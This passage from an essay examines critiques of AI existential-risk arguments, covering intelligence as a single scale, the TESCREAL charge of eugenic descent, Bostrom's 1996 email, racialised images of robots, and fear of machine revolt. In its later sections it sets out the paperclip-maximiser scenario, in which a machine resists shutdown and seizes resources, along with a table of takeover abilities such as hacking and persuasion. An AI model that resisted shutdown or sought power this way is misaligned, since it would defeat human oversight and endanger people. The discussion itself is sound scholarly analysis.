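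Cave's point about jobs has held up less well. He suggested that commentators worried about lawyers and journalists losing their jobs because intelligence distinguishes the professional class, when AI was more likely to harm already marginalised people. Language models have since become very good at writing and programming while robots remain clumsy, so there were sound reasons to worry about office work. Poor people and migrants can still suffer more from automated decisions about benefits or policing, which do not require an especially intelligent machine.

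Finally, Cave suggests that Westerners fear superintelligence because they have long been told that superior minds are natural masters, and so expect superior machines to enslave them. In his view, affluent white men have the most to lose, because claims of superior intelligence have justified their position for centuries. They must either submit to the machines or abandon the ideology. People whom that ideology already ranks at the bottom may worry less about a new superior being.

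This could explain why the fear is attractive, but the risk argument doesn't depend on Aristotle's belief that the clever are entitled to rule. Risk theorists say that a capable machine might be able to take control, whether or not it had any right to, and most of them think that would be a disaster.

### One formula for every mind

The single scale reached AI theory in its purest form in 2007, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence meant to apply to any person, animal or machine. They had collected dozens of existing definitions and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

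Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across every environment a computer could produce, with each reward weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit of program halves the weight.

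Suppose there were only two environments, with programs 2 and 5 bits long. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.23. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one would score about 0.16, so it would count as less intelligent despite mastering the harder task.

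Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a real agent's score. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that changing the language can move an agent from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. The formula therefore gives a single ranking only after someone has chosen a language, which determines what counts as simple.

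Legg and Hutter drew on psychologists, including Binet and Spearman. They also quoted a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, which describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability". The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the statement for the *Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that suggested genes contribute to racial gaps in IQ. It also said that average IQ scores differed between races and that genes might be part of the reason. Microsoft researchers used the same definition in 2023 when they argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

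These citations are embarrassing, but the formula contains no racial claim. It doesn't compare human groups or use test scores, and someone could accept it while believing that all peoples have identical abilities. Legg and Hutter kept the idea that one number can compare any two minds, but their number is a weighted total, whereas Spearman's g was supposed to be a common cause. A decathlon score is also a total, and calculating it doesn't require the javelin and the 1,500 metres to depend on the same underlying ability.

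### Mice, Einstein and the cockroach

Popular writing about superintelligence usually presents intelligence as a ladder instead of using the formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a well-known version in 2008, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on one line, and Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence*. Torres says in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that believers in an intelligence explosion expect a machine to tower over people as people tower over the cockroach.

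The ladder looks like Galton's grades with extra rungs, but Yudkowsky's purpose was almost the opposite. He complained that people imagine a huge distance between the village idiot and Einstein, when the two are practically in the same place on a scale that includes mice. This implies that differences between people are too small to justify much.

The weakness of the ladder is that being better at one task doesn't mean being better at others. A Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can remember thousands of places where it has buried seeds, which few professors could do. Kelly and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among language models' achievements, yet the models they tested still misread pictures that people find easy, so such systems have no sensible place on the ladder.

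### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenic descent

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on algorithmic bias, and Torres, a longtermist until about 2019, make a much harsher claim than Cave. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, *The TESCREAL bundle*, traces the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century eugenics. AGI usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because the same people kept turning up in several movements and listing every affiliation had become unmanageable.

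Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children. Second-wave eugenicists, from the 1990s, hoped to improve people within a generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Gebru and Torres place the seven ideologies in the second wave. The links in the table come from Globaia, which summarises the paper's evidence for each one.

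| Ideology | Central idea | Link that Gebru and Torres draw |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to outgrow human limits | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, led the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit | Members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will transform history | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk |
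| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wanted it to be "transhuman" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Prominent members dwell on IQ and cite Charles Murray |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | One organisation tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
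| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom wrote that a massacre could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

The evidence is uneven. Huxley is a real historical link, since he promoted both eugenics and transhumanism, although he also co-wrote a book in 1935 attacking Nazi race theory. The scoring scheme deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for scores above 120, so it ranked people in a way Terman would have recognised. The cosmist link is much weaker. Wanting to build a mind greater than a human one is eugenics only if eugenics means any attempt to surpass present humans. That definition leaves out what made eugenics monstrous, which was that someone decided who may have children. The remark about massacres concerns a different moral question.

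Descent from eugenics is also weak evidence that a field still holds eugenic attitudes, because so much else descends from eugenics. Galton introduced correlation into statistics, and Karl Pearson, who held a professorship of eugenics, developed it. Researchers who audit software for racial bias now rely on such methods. To show that AGI research has kept the old attitudes, Gebru and Torres need evidence of current conduct. Their examples from mailing lists, blogs and hiring schemes are more relevant than the connection to Huxley.

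Gebru and Torres also have an argument against AGI that does not depend on eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated use, but a system meant to do anything has no stated use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They therefore urge researchers to give up AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. They add that the race for AGI uses energy and data in ways that harm marginalised people. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the institute that Gebru founded, says that talk of "safety" helps developers avoid responsibility. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as the field's guiding goal, arguing that researchers cannot agree on what it is and that debating it has produced controversy instead of shared aims.

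The argument about testing is good, but a system with a defined task can still be dangerous, such as a program that designs toxins. Many risk theorists would welcome the recommendation anyway. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AGI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while Gebru thinks it already harms people and wants researchers to drop it.

Torres agrees that extinction would be terrible but doubts that AI would have the means to cause it. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they find the published scenarios, such as swarms of mosquito-like robots, far-fetched. They regard the reply that a superintelligence would think of something better as an appeal to magic. That kind of reply can be reasonable. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it, but thousands of games support that expectation,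 and nobody has a comparable record of machines trying to kill everyone.

### Bostrom's email

The most notorious evidence is a message that Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 during a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. Bostrom wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said he meant a lower average IQ, and denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He then wrote a sentence containing a racial slur to show what he thought most people would hear. He argued that such bluntness appealed to him and others on the list but might not work on outsiders.

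In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the archive, Bostrom published the message himself with an apology. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he says that the message "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", calls the slur repulsive and says that he apologised at the time, within 24 hours. He attributes some differences in cognitive ability to unequal education, nutrition and health care, and calls this a moral travesty. He says that whether genes also contribute to group differences is outside his field, and he leaves the question to others. He rejects eugenics as most people understand the word, but favours wide parental choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

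Torres reads Bostrom's apology as an evasion because he apologised for the slur but left the claim about intelligence standing, and finds it hard not to conclude that he still believes it. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, says the main problem was the worldview, not the writing style. Some effective altruists were nearly as critical. Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words as "reprehensible", and *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* calls the apology defensive. His defenders argued, as in *I Support Bostrom*, that nobody should judge him by what he wrote as a student decades earlier and has since disowned. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that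 it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

Torres's conclusion goes further than the text supports, because Bostrom disowns the whole email, including its claim about intelligence. But he could easily have written that the claim was false, and he didn't, so readers who wanted him to say so had reason to be dissatisfied.

Torres also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, in which Bostrom worried that people with less intellectual talent might have more children. His term for this, "dysgenic", is a eugenicist's word, and it is fair to object to it. Torres's article leaves out that, in the same passage, Bostrom says IQ scores had been rising and evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it. The paper's argument about badly programmed superintelligence doesn't rely on the concern about birth rates.

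### Whether the seven ideologies belong together

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the fullest reply to the grouping, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except voting, free speech and equal laws.

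Brennan argues that it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that Torres finds little evidence of anyone acting on the movements' more alarming thought experiments. In Brennan's view, the dispute between Torres and longtermists over priorities is really about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change.

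Gebru and Torres had already granted part of this. Jaiswal reports their view that the ideologies drive the race for AGI even though not everyone who works on it subscribes to them. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists. These concessions answer the complaint about membership but weaken the case for guilt by association. If a person can hold one belief without the rest, a racist message from an Extropian in 1996 is weak evidence about an effective altruist who started worrying about AI in 2023. Brennan's essay doesn't address the charge of eugenic descent, including the scoring scheme and the citations of Murray.

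### The capability premise as a list

Quanta Magazine observed in 2022 that Bostrom never precisely defined intelligence in *Superintelligence*. That would be a serious gap if the risk argument needed a single scale, but its capability premise can instead be that machines could come to exceed humans at each of several particular abilities. Bostrom says in the book that learning a future machine had an IQ of 6,455 would give no idea of what it could do. He instead lists particular "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation, strategy and technological research.

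| Ability | What it could let a machine do | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Steal money, copy itself, disable infrastructure | Means premise |
| Persuasion | Get people to do physical work or leave it running | Means premise |
| Planning | See that resources and survival serve its goal, and act on it | Power-seeking premise |
| Research | Invent weapons or better machines | Means premise and intelligence explosion |

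This version doesn't require a common factor behind the four abilities. Neither does the usual definition of superintelligence, which is exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine that beats every human at each ability ranks first under any weighting. The weights matter only when the machine is better at some things and worse at others, and then the useful question is whether its strengths are enough to do harm. The goal premise also survives, because skill at hacking doesn't guarantee concern for people any more than general intelligence does.

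If intelligence is not a single scale, the argument can no longer assume that a machine with one ability has the others. Suppose a takeover would need four abilities, and a machine has an 80% chance of reaching the necessary level in each. If the abilities always rise together, the chance of getting all four is 80%. If they are independent, it is about 41%. Placing intelligence on a ladder assumes that they rise together without arguing for it. It also suggests that machines will reach "human level" on a single date, when they may pass people at programming years before they can run a laboratory.

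Some evidence suggests that the abilities do rise together. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single statistical component accounted for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of common tests. But larger models with more training data tend to do better at everything, which could produce the correlation without any general ability, much as Thomson's overlapping samples did. The tests also did not cover abilities such as taking over a power grid.

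The idea of an intelligence explosion also needs restating, because Good based it on a machine better than people at every intellectual activity. In 2010 Chalmers restated it for any self-amplifying capacity, meaning one that lets a system create another system with more of it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. A machine could repeatedly improve its successors' research skill without being any good at persuasion, so an explosion does not require general intelligence. But to conclude that the result would be dangerous, one has to show that hacking, planning or persuasion would improve along with research.

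The explosion also depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If a machine starts with a research skill of 100 and each generation is 10% better than the last, its twentieth successor reaches about 673. If instead the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the skill never reaches 120. Calling the quantity "intelligence" doesn't establish which case is real.

Research consists of many tasks. If machines did 90% of the work instantly but the other 10%, such as running experiments and building chips, took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. That limit would disappear if machines learned to speed up the slow part too. Even with the limit, a machine might already be far better than people at hacking and persuasion, and the danger from those abilities doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

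## White robots, machine servants and the fear of revolt

Films, advertisements and news articles often picture AI as a humanoid robot, usually a white one, though a machine could hack, persuade and plan without a face. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that this habit comes from old ideas about which people are intelligent and fit to rule. Other scholars argue that stories of robots turning on their makers retell slave revolts. Both arguments start from popular culture, so they affect the argument for existential risk only to the extent that risk theorists rely on the same pictures and stories.

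### Four kinds of evidence and three explanations

Cave and Dihal write "white" for the colour and "White" for the race. They find both in four places:

- Humanoid robots: common research models such as Nao and Pepper have white plastic shells. Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, has a white woman's face.
- Chatbots and voice assistants: these have no skin, but they do have accents. A former Apple employee who worked on Siri recalled asking about African American English when the team was covering Singaporean and Indian English. His boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market".
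- Stock images: the more human the robots look, the more European their features are.
- Film and television: white actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the androids of *Blade Runner*, and voice the bodiless computers in *2001* and *Her*.

To explain the pattern, they use the "white racial frame", the sociologist Joe Feagin's 2006 term for the stereotypes, stories, images and emotions through which white people in the English-speaking West see race. The frame links physical features to character and ranks people by both. Someone who doubts a helpline adviser's competence on hearing a Nigerian accent is using it, perhaps without noticing.

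The simplest explanation for why these machines are usually depicted as white is that most of the people who design and draw them are white and regard their own looks as neutral. Cave and Dihal think this explanation is incomplete, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as non-white. Ming the Merciless, the alien emperor introduced in the *Flash Gordon* comic in 1934, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a West Indian caricature.

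Their second explanation is that the frame associates white people with intelligence, professional skill and power, which people also expect of AI. Someone who pictures doctors as white will also picture a machine that does a doctor's job as white.

The third explanation is that robot servants let white people imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it. Much of the leisure of wealthy people depends on the work of badly paid women of colour, which robots could do instead. Cave and Dihal point out that advertisements for household robots mostly show white families. But advertisers tend to show the customers they hope to attract, and a grey box that cleaned the floor would replace the cleaner just as well. The explanation therefore does little to show why the robot itself should be white.

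Their argument about power is the most relevant to existential risk. They write that White audiences cannot imagine Black machines surpassing them, so these audiences imagine "superlatives of themselves", such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator or Alicia Vikander's Ava in *Ex Machina*. The rebels are White even in *Blade Runner*, whose plot they regard as broadly a slave rebellion.

Ming is an awkward case for this claim because he is a would-be conqueror from a period when many white people feared that East Asians would overrun them. Cave and Dihal could answer that readers feared Ming without thinking him their superior. That would save the claim, but it would also mean that white audiences can fear defeat by people they look down on. Casting is another problem. Hollywood has given white actors most leading roles of every kind, so a white Terminator is unsurprising. Showing that AI characters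 are unusually white would require comparing them with other leading characters in films of the same period.

### Whether people see race in a robot

Cave and Dihal rely on experiments for evidence that people see race in machines. In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) adapted a 2002 test that psychologists use to study police shootings. Participants see a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and have less than a second to decide whether to shoot. In the original study, participants shot armed Black men faster than armed white men, and were quicker to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men.

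Bartneck and colleagues added pictures of the robot Nao in the skin tones of Black and white people. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), 163 people took part. They showed the same bias towards the robots as towards the humans. When asked about the robots' race, 53% to 70% of participants, depending on the experiment, chose the race that matched the robot's colour, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

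This is weaker evidence about ordinary robots than it seems, because the team used human skin tones instead of Nao's usual white plastic, as Bartneck explained to Ackerman (2018) in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*. People evidently see a robot as white when it has the colour of a white person's skin, but the result doesn't show whether they see a white plastic shell the same way. That question matters more to Cave and Dihal, since most of the robots they discuss are plastic. Several companies told Ackerman that they made home robots white because white goes with the furniture.

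Another objection was that the experiment had prompted participants to think about race. They had rated Black and white Americans before the shooting task and saw humans and robots mixed together. Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, ran a pilot study without such reminders and found that a robot's skin colour made no significant difference to how people judged its emotions, which is a different task from deciding whether to shoot.

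Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, repeated the shooting task with robots only and asked participants about race afterwards. Part of the bias remained. The 106 participants took longer to spare an unarmed black robot than an unarmed white one, by about 5 milliseconds in the first half of the test and 8 in the second. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast.

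In a second experiment, 312 people saw brown robots as well as black and white ones, and the overall bias was no longer statistically significant, though it remained for one of the three robot models. Adding brown robots also made race harder to identify. Only 28% of participants called the black robot Black or African American, compared with 47% in the first experiment. The researchers suspect that a greater variety of robots reduces the bias, but say further studies are needed to confirm this. Cave and Dihal cite the paper as evidence that the bias carries over to robots, but the sentence they quote describes the 2018 experiment, and they leave out the result with brown robots.

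Other studies suggest that people bring their existing prejudices to robots. In Bartneck's podcast *Robots and Racism* (2019), the psychologist Friederike Eyssel described showing Germans the same picture of a robot with either a German or a Turkish name. They rated the robot more highly when it had a German name. When Eyssel's team showed white Americans a lighter and a darker robot, there was no overall difference in how much of a mind people thought each had. A difference appeared only when the team separated people with strong anti-Black prejudice from the rest.

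In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018), Megan Strait and colleagues compared online comments about three lifelike female robots. The Black and Asian robots each attracted more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one. But the study used only one robot for each race, so it is hard to separate the effect of race from other differences between the robots and their videos.

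*From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In two experiments, 1,038 people chose robots to work on a building site, in a hospital, as a home tutor or on a sports field. Each robot came in four skin tones, silver and teal. Participants favoured lighter skin tones for the hospital and tutoring, and were more willing to choose darker ones for building and sport. Seeing pictures of human workers shifted their choices further towards the stereotypes.

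Scientific American reported that silver and teal were the most popular robot colours for every job. One proposed explanation is that people use neutral colours to avoid a sensitive choice when the robot looks more human. If so, some people notice race in robots and prefer to leave it out. They may then see a metallic robot as having no race, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people imagine intelligent machines as white by default.

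### Two image searches and a quarrel

The evidence about stock images is thinner than the evidence from experiments. It consists mainly of two Google searches that Cave and Dihal made on 13 April 2020, for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot". *The White of the AI*, a hostile essay in Quillette, counts 39 images in Cave and Dihal's paper, 35 of them from the searches. The first search produced mostly brains, circuits and blue backgrounds. The second produced white robots, but its 18 pictures showed fewer than ten different ones.

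This complaint about the sample is fair, because two searches on one day are weak evidence of how AI looked in other media, or how it has looked since image generators became common. A later guide, *Better Images of AI* (2023), also treats white humanoid robots as a cliché of the field, but Dihal co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. A better test would have people who did not know the theory classify the faces in thousands of pictures from several years.

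The Quillette essay is less convincing on other points. It compares a white robot to a white fridge or bathtub, but those don't have humanlike faces. It accuses Cave and Dihal of hiding counterexamples such as the television series *Westworld* and the Japanese androids of the engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro, but their paper names *Westworld* as an exception and quotes a remark that most lifelike robots look either Asian or Caucasian. Cave and Dihal think many designers make machines white without thinking about it, and they don't claim that anyone is conspiring to keep people out of AI.

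The philosopher Park (2021), a friendlier critic, objects in *More than Skin Deep* that Cave and Dihal neglect gender. Fourteen of the eighteen robots in the second search have square jaws and broad shoulders, and several rest their chins on their hands like Rodin's *Thinker*. Commercial products such as Alexa mostly have gentle female voices. Journalists and philosophers picture AI as a solitary man thinking, while companies market it as an attentive woman. This matters to the risk argument because the solitary thinker is much easier to imagine taking over the world.

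Park also disputes that screen AI always stands for white superiority. Park reads the Terminator, which arrives at night with glowing red eyes, as a "dark" savage threatening white humanity. Cave and Dihal instead follow Dyer, who treats Schwarzenegger's muscles as a triumph of mind over body. Schwarzenegger is weak evidence about what white audiences fear if he can stand for both whiteness and its opposite, and neither method can show which reading is right.

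Cave and Dihal replied to Park that a cast can be varied without being diverse, since white machines can be heroes, helpers or killers while nonwhite machines get only stereotyped parts. In *Ex Machina*, the white robot Ava talks, schemes and escapes. The East Asian robot Kyoko is a silent servant, and a Black robot appears without a head.

The film is still a poor example of AI as exclusively white. Three of its seven robots are white and three clearly are not. An actor of Hispanic background plays the genius who builds them, and the pale young programmer is the fool whom Ava leaves locked in the house. The film better supports the narrower claim in the answer to Park, that white machines get the best parts, than the original claim that AI on screen is nearly always white.

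### Slaves, serfs and robots

The idea that machines might overthrow people is older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

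Butler's reasoning comes from Darwin, although he wrote during the American Civil War and a month before British troops invaded Māori land in the Waikato. The slaves in his letter are the people who already spend their lives tending engines, so he feared people becoming slaves more than slaves rebelling.

Louis Chude-Sokei, a scholar of Black literature and music, argues in *The Sound of Culture* (2016) that white people developed their ideas about machines and about Black people together. One of his examples is Joice Heth, an old enslaved woman whom the showman P. T. Barnum exhibited in 1835 as George Washington's 161-year-old nurse. When ticket sales fell, a newspaper published a letter claiming that Heth was an automaton made of whalebone, rubber and springs, and people came back to look. The trick worked partly because slaveholding society already treated people like Heth as tools.

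Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and look human, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. A visitor who pities them persuades one of the scientists to make them more like people. The robots then rebel and kill everyone except a builder who still works with his hands.

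*R.U.R.* addresses race openly when the factory's manager plans to prevent future revolts by making robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another. But the play is about the fear of any exploited class rising up, including enslaved Africans. Serfdom was a European institution, and Čapek was writing soon after the Russian Revolution.

In *Touching Menace*, Cassemere-Stanfield (2023) finds the same pattern in American culture, where AI is often imagined both as the next stage of humanity and as a slave that may take its master's place. Park thinks such stories also express guilt, because a rebellious servant reminds white people of what slaveholders did. *Do robots have race?* describes a practical problem that this association with slavery creates for engineers. A dark-skinned robot butler would repeat racist ideas about who ought to serve, but making every robot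 white would do nothing about the lack of variety.

In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora focus more on service than on revolt. They argue that modern Western ideas of freedom have depended on someone else doing the drudgery, first slaves and servants and now machines. The machines hide people who still do the work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for example, people earn small sums for tasks that customers may think software performs. This argument doesn't depend on a hidden fear of revolt, and anyone can check it by finding out who does the work.

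### The paperclip machine is not a rebel

If risk theorists were simply retelling *R.U.R.*, their best-known example should contain a resentful servant. Bostrom published it in 2003, and it has become a standard illustration of the goal and power-seeking premises. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People give a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.
2. More metal, energy and factories mean more paperclips, so the machine acquires them.
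3. If people switched it off there would be fewer paperclips, so it stops them from doing so.
4. Farmland and human bodies also contain useful matter, so it uses those too.

The example is deliberately silly to show that a harmless goal could have terrible results. The machine has no face, race or grievance. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such a machine would neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He also warned against expecting other minds to resemble ours, citing old magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if aliens would share human tastes.

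| | Robots in *R.U.R.* | Paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|
| What they want | To stop serving and to rule | To make paperclips, as instructed |
| Why they kill people | They see them as enemies | People are obstacles and raw material |
| What might have prevented it | Treating the robots justly, or not making them | Choosing a better goal, or not building the machine |

The enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a closer precedent for the paperclip machine. The broom is also a servant, but it floods the house by obeying its order to fetch water.

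The critics can point to one early work of the theory that, like fiction, compares machines to slaves. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, a line risk theorists often quote. In the same article, he compared this problem to that of slave owners, who want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His point still makes sense without the comparison, because a system clever enough to find its own methods may find some that its owner would have forbidden.

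Some of the risk literature is less careful than Yudkowsky's warning. In *AI going rogue?*, a review led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI "prevail". Their examples include Harvey, who expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", and Beltramini, who defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. They also quote a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which describes "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" as if they were a rival population.

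The finding is hard to interpret because Bareis and colleagues don't report how many of the 81 papers make this mistake. They also use "anthropomorphic" broadly, to cover comparisons between human and machine abilities as well as claims that machines will be conscious. The capability premise is such a comparison, but like saying that a crane can lift more than a person, it doesn't require picturing the machine as human. Their sample also leaves out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place.

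The review's criticism is strongest against papers that make the danger depend on a machine becoming conscious. Those papers add a doubtful claim that the risk argument doesn't need. Readers can make a similar mistake if they imagine the machine as a prisoner facing execution, because the power-seeking premise doesn't depend on the machine feeling fear.

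## Fear of superintelligence as fear of losing dominance

The fear of superintelligence may come from stories about rebellious servants, or from a fear of losing dominance. Syed Mustafa Ali, who works on computing and race at the Open University in Britain, argued in 2019 that white Westerners face challenges to their dominance over the rest of the world and mistake the end of that dominance for the end of the world. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has offered a similar explanation about capitalists rather than white people. Both explanations imply that some groups fear AI more than others, which surveys can partly test.

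### From apocalypse to White Crisis

Ali starts from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a genre of popular books by roboticists and AI researchers, including Moravec. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in these books. The writers are frustrated with the present world, look forward to a heavenly new one, and expect people to enter it in purified bodies. In the technological version, the new world is virtual. People enter it by copying their minds into machines, and they become immortal because the copies can be copied again.

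Ali accepts this comparison but objects that Geraci says almost nothing about race. Ali asks who is included when Geraci writes of "our" religious concerns. The body these writers want to leave behind has skin, so other people see it as having a race.

Ali also thinks Geraci neglected Islam. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and saw Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. In Ali's account, belief in the last days, war against Muslims and the conquest of the Americas were therefore connected from the start. Geraci has since made a similar point in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, where he writes that apocalyptic thinking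 ran through medieval Europe, especially as Europeans dealt with Muslims.

Ali's other main idea, taken largely from the geographer Alastair Bonnett, is White Crisis, a period when non-white people increasingly challenge white dominance and white people grow anxious about losing it. His examples of White Crisis literature are Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), Ronald Segal's *The Race War* (1966) and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He regards Donald Trump's first election and Brexit as responses to the latest crisis. Bonnett noticed that in Britain around 1900, warnings of white racial decline were most common when white supremacy was most openly popular.

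Put in order, Ali's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since 1492, Europeans have dominated a world order that ranks them as fully human and other peoples as less than human.
2. People at the top of this order tend to experience a threat to it as a threat to the world itself.
3. Non-white people are now contesting the ranking, which has brought on a new White Crisis.
4. If everyone counts as human, being human no longer sets anyone above anyone else.
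5. Transhumanism offers a new rank above the human, and the people best placed to occupy it are mostly white and Western.
6. The old ranking of human over subhuman can then become a ranking of transhuman over human, with the same people on top.
7. The community that hopes for and fears superintelligent AI is overwhelmingly white, male and Western.
8. So talk of existential risk from AI is partly a response to White Crisis, and it helps to preserve white dominance.

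Ali calls this pattern "algorithmic racism", a phrase more often used for biased software. He means that racial ranking works like a program that repeats one procedure on new inputs. The procedure has ranked Christians above infidels and white people above everyone else, and it may next rank enhanced people above unenhanced people.

He concedes that White Crisis is only one of many sources of transhumanism, and that talk of existential risk may be a strategy only at the level of rhetoric. But he then goes much further, claiming that the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI should be judged on political grounds, not philosophical, theological or scientific ones. This is hard to accept, because whether a program could break into the computers that run a power grid is a technical question. The claim is more reasonable if it is about what the warnings do for the people who make them, such as giving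 them authority and a heroic role.

The argument is weakest where it moves from hope to fear. The writers Geraci studies promise paradise, whereas risk theorists warn of extinction. If white people planned to keep their rank by merging with machines, a machine that killed everyone would defeat that plan. Ali can answer that apocalyptic religion has always combined hope and fear, since the catastrophe comes before the new world and the faithful survive it. He describes risk experts as "white saviors" who volunteer to solve a problem that people like them have created. This account fits Bostrom, who writes about both the dangers and potential benefits of superintelligence, better than it fits people who would be happy if nobody ever built one.

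The dates are also weak evidence that the two fears are connected. White Crisis supposedly recurs, and the three books Ali cites come from 1920, 1966 and 2017. Čapek's play about murderous robots opened in 1921 and Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared in 1965, both within a year of one of those books. But Butler wrote in 1863, Turing lectured in 1951 and Bostrom published in 2002, all more than a decade from any of them. If a crisis occurs every few decades and lasts for years, most warnings about machines will fall near one. A historian would need letters or notes in which the people who gave these warnings connected the two fears.

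### Whiteness in the place of God

Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, strengthens the thesis. He had previously treated religion as the background from which racial thinking emerged. Following the literary scholar Jared Hickman, he now argues that race is itself a religious idea, because Europeans who ranked all peoples gave themselves the position that God had held in the older order. On this view, Wynter and others who describe a shift from a religious to a secular ranking have missed how much of the religion survived.

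Ali calls that top position the "God-spot". He explains its political side using Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and who defined the sovereign as whoever can decide when the law does not apply. Ali's example is that powerful states such as the US and China have kept blocking a United Nations treaty against autonomous weapons. States that can do this stand above the law that others have to obey. Ali suggests that whiteness is now trying to take the God-spot in the form of AI, which would watch and control people and could decide who dies.

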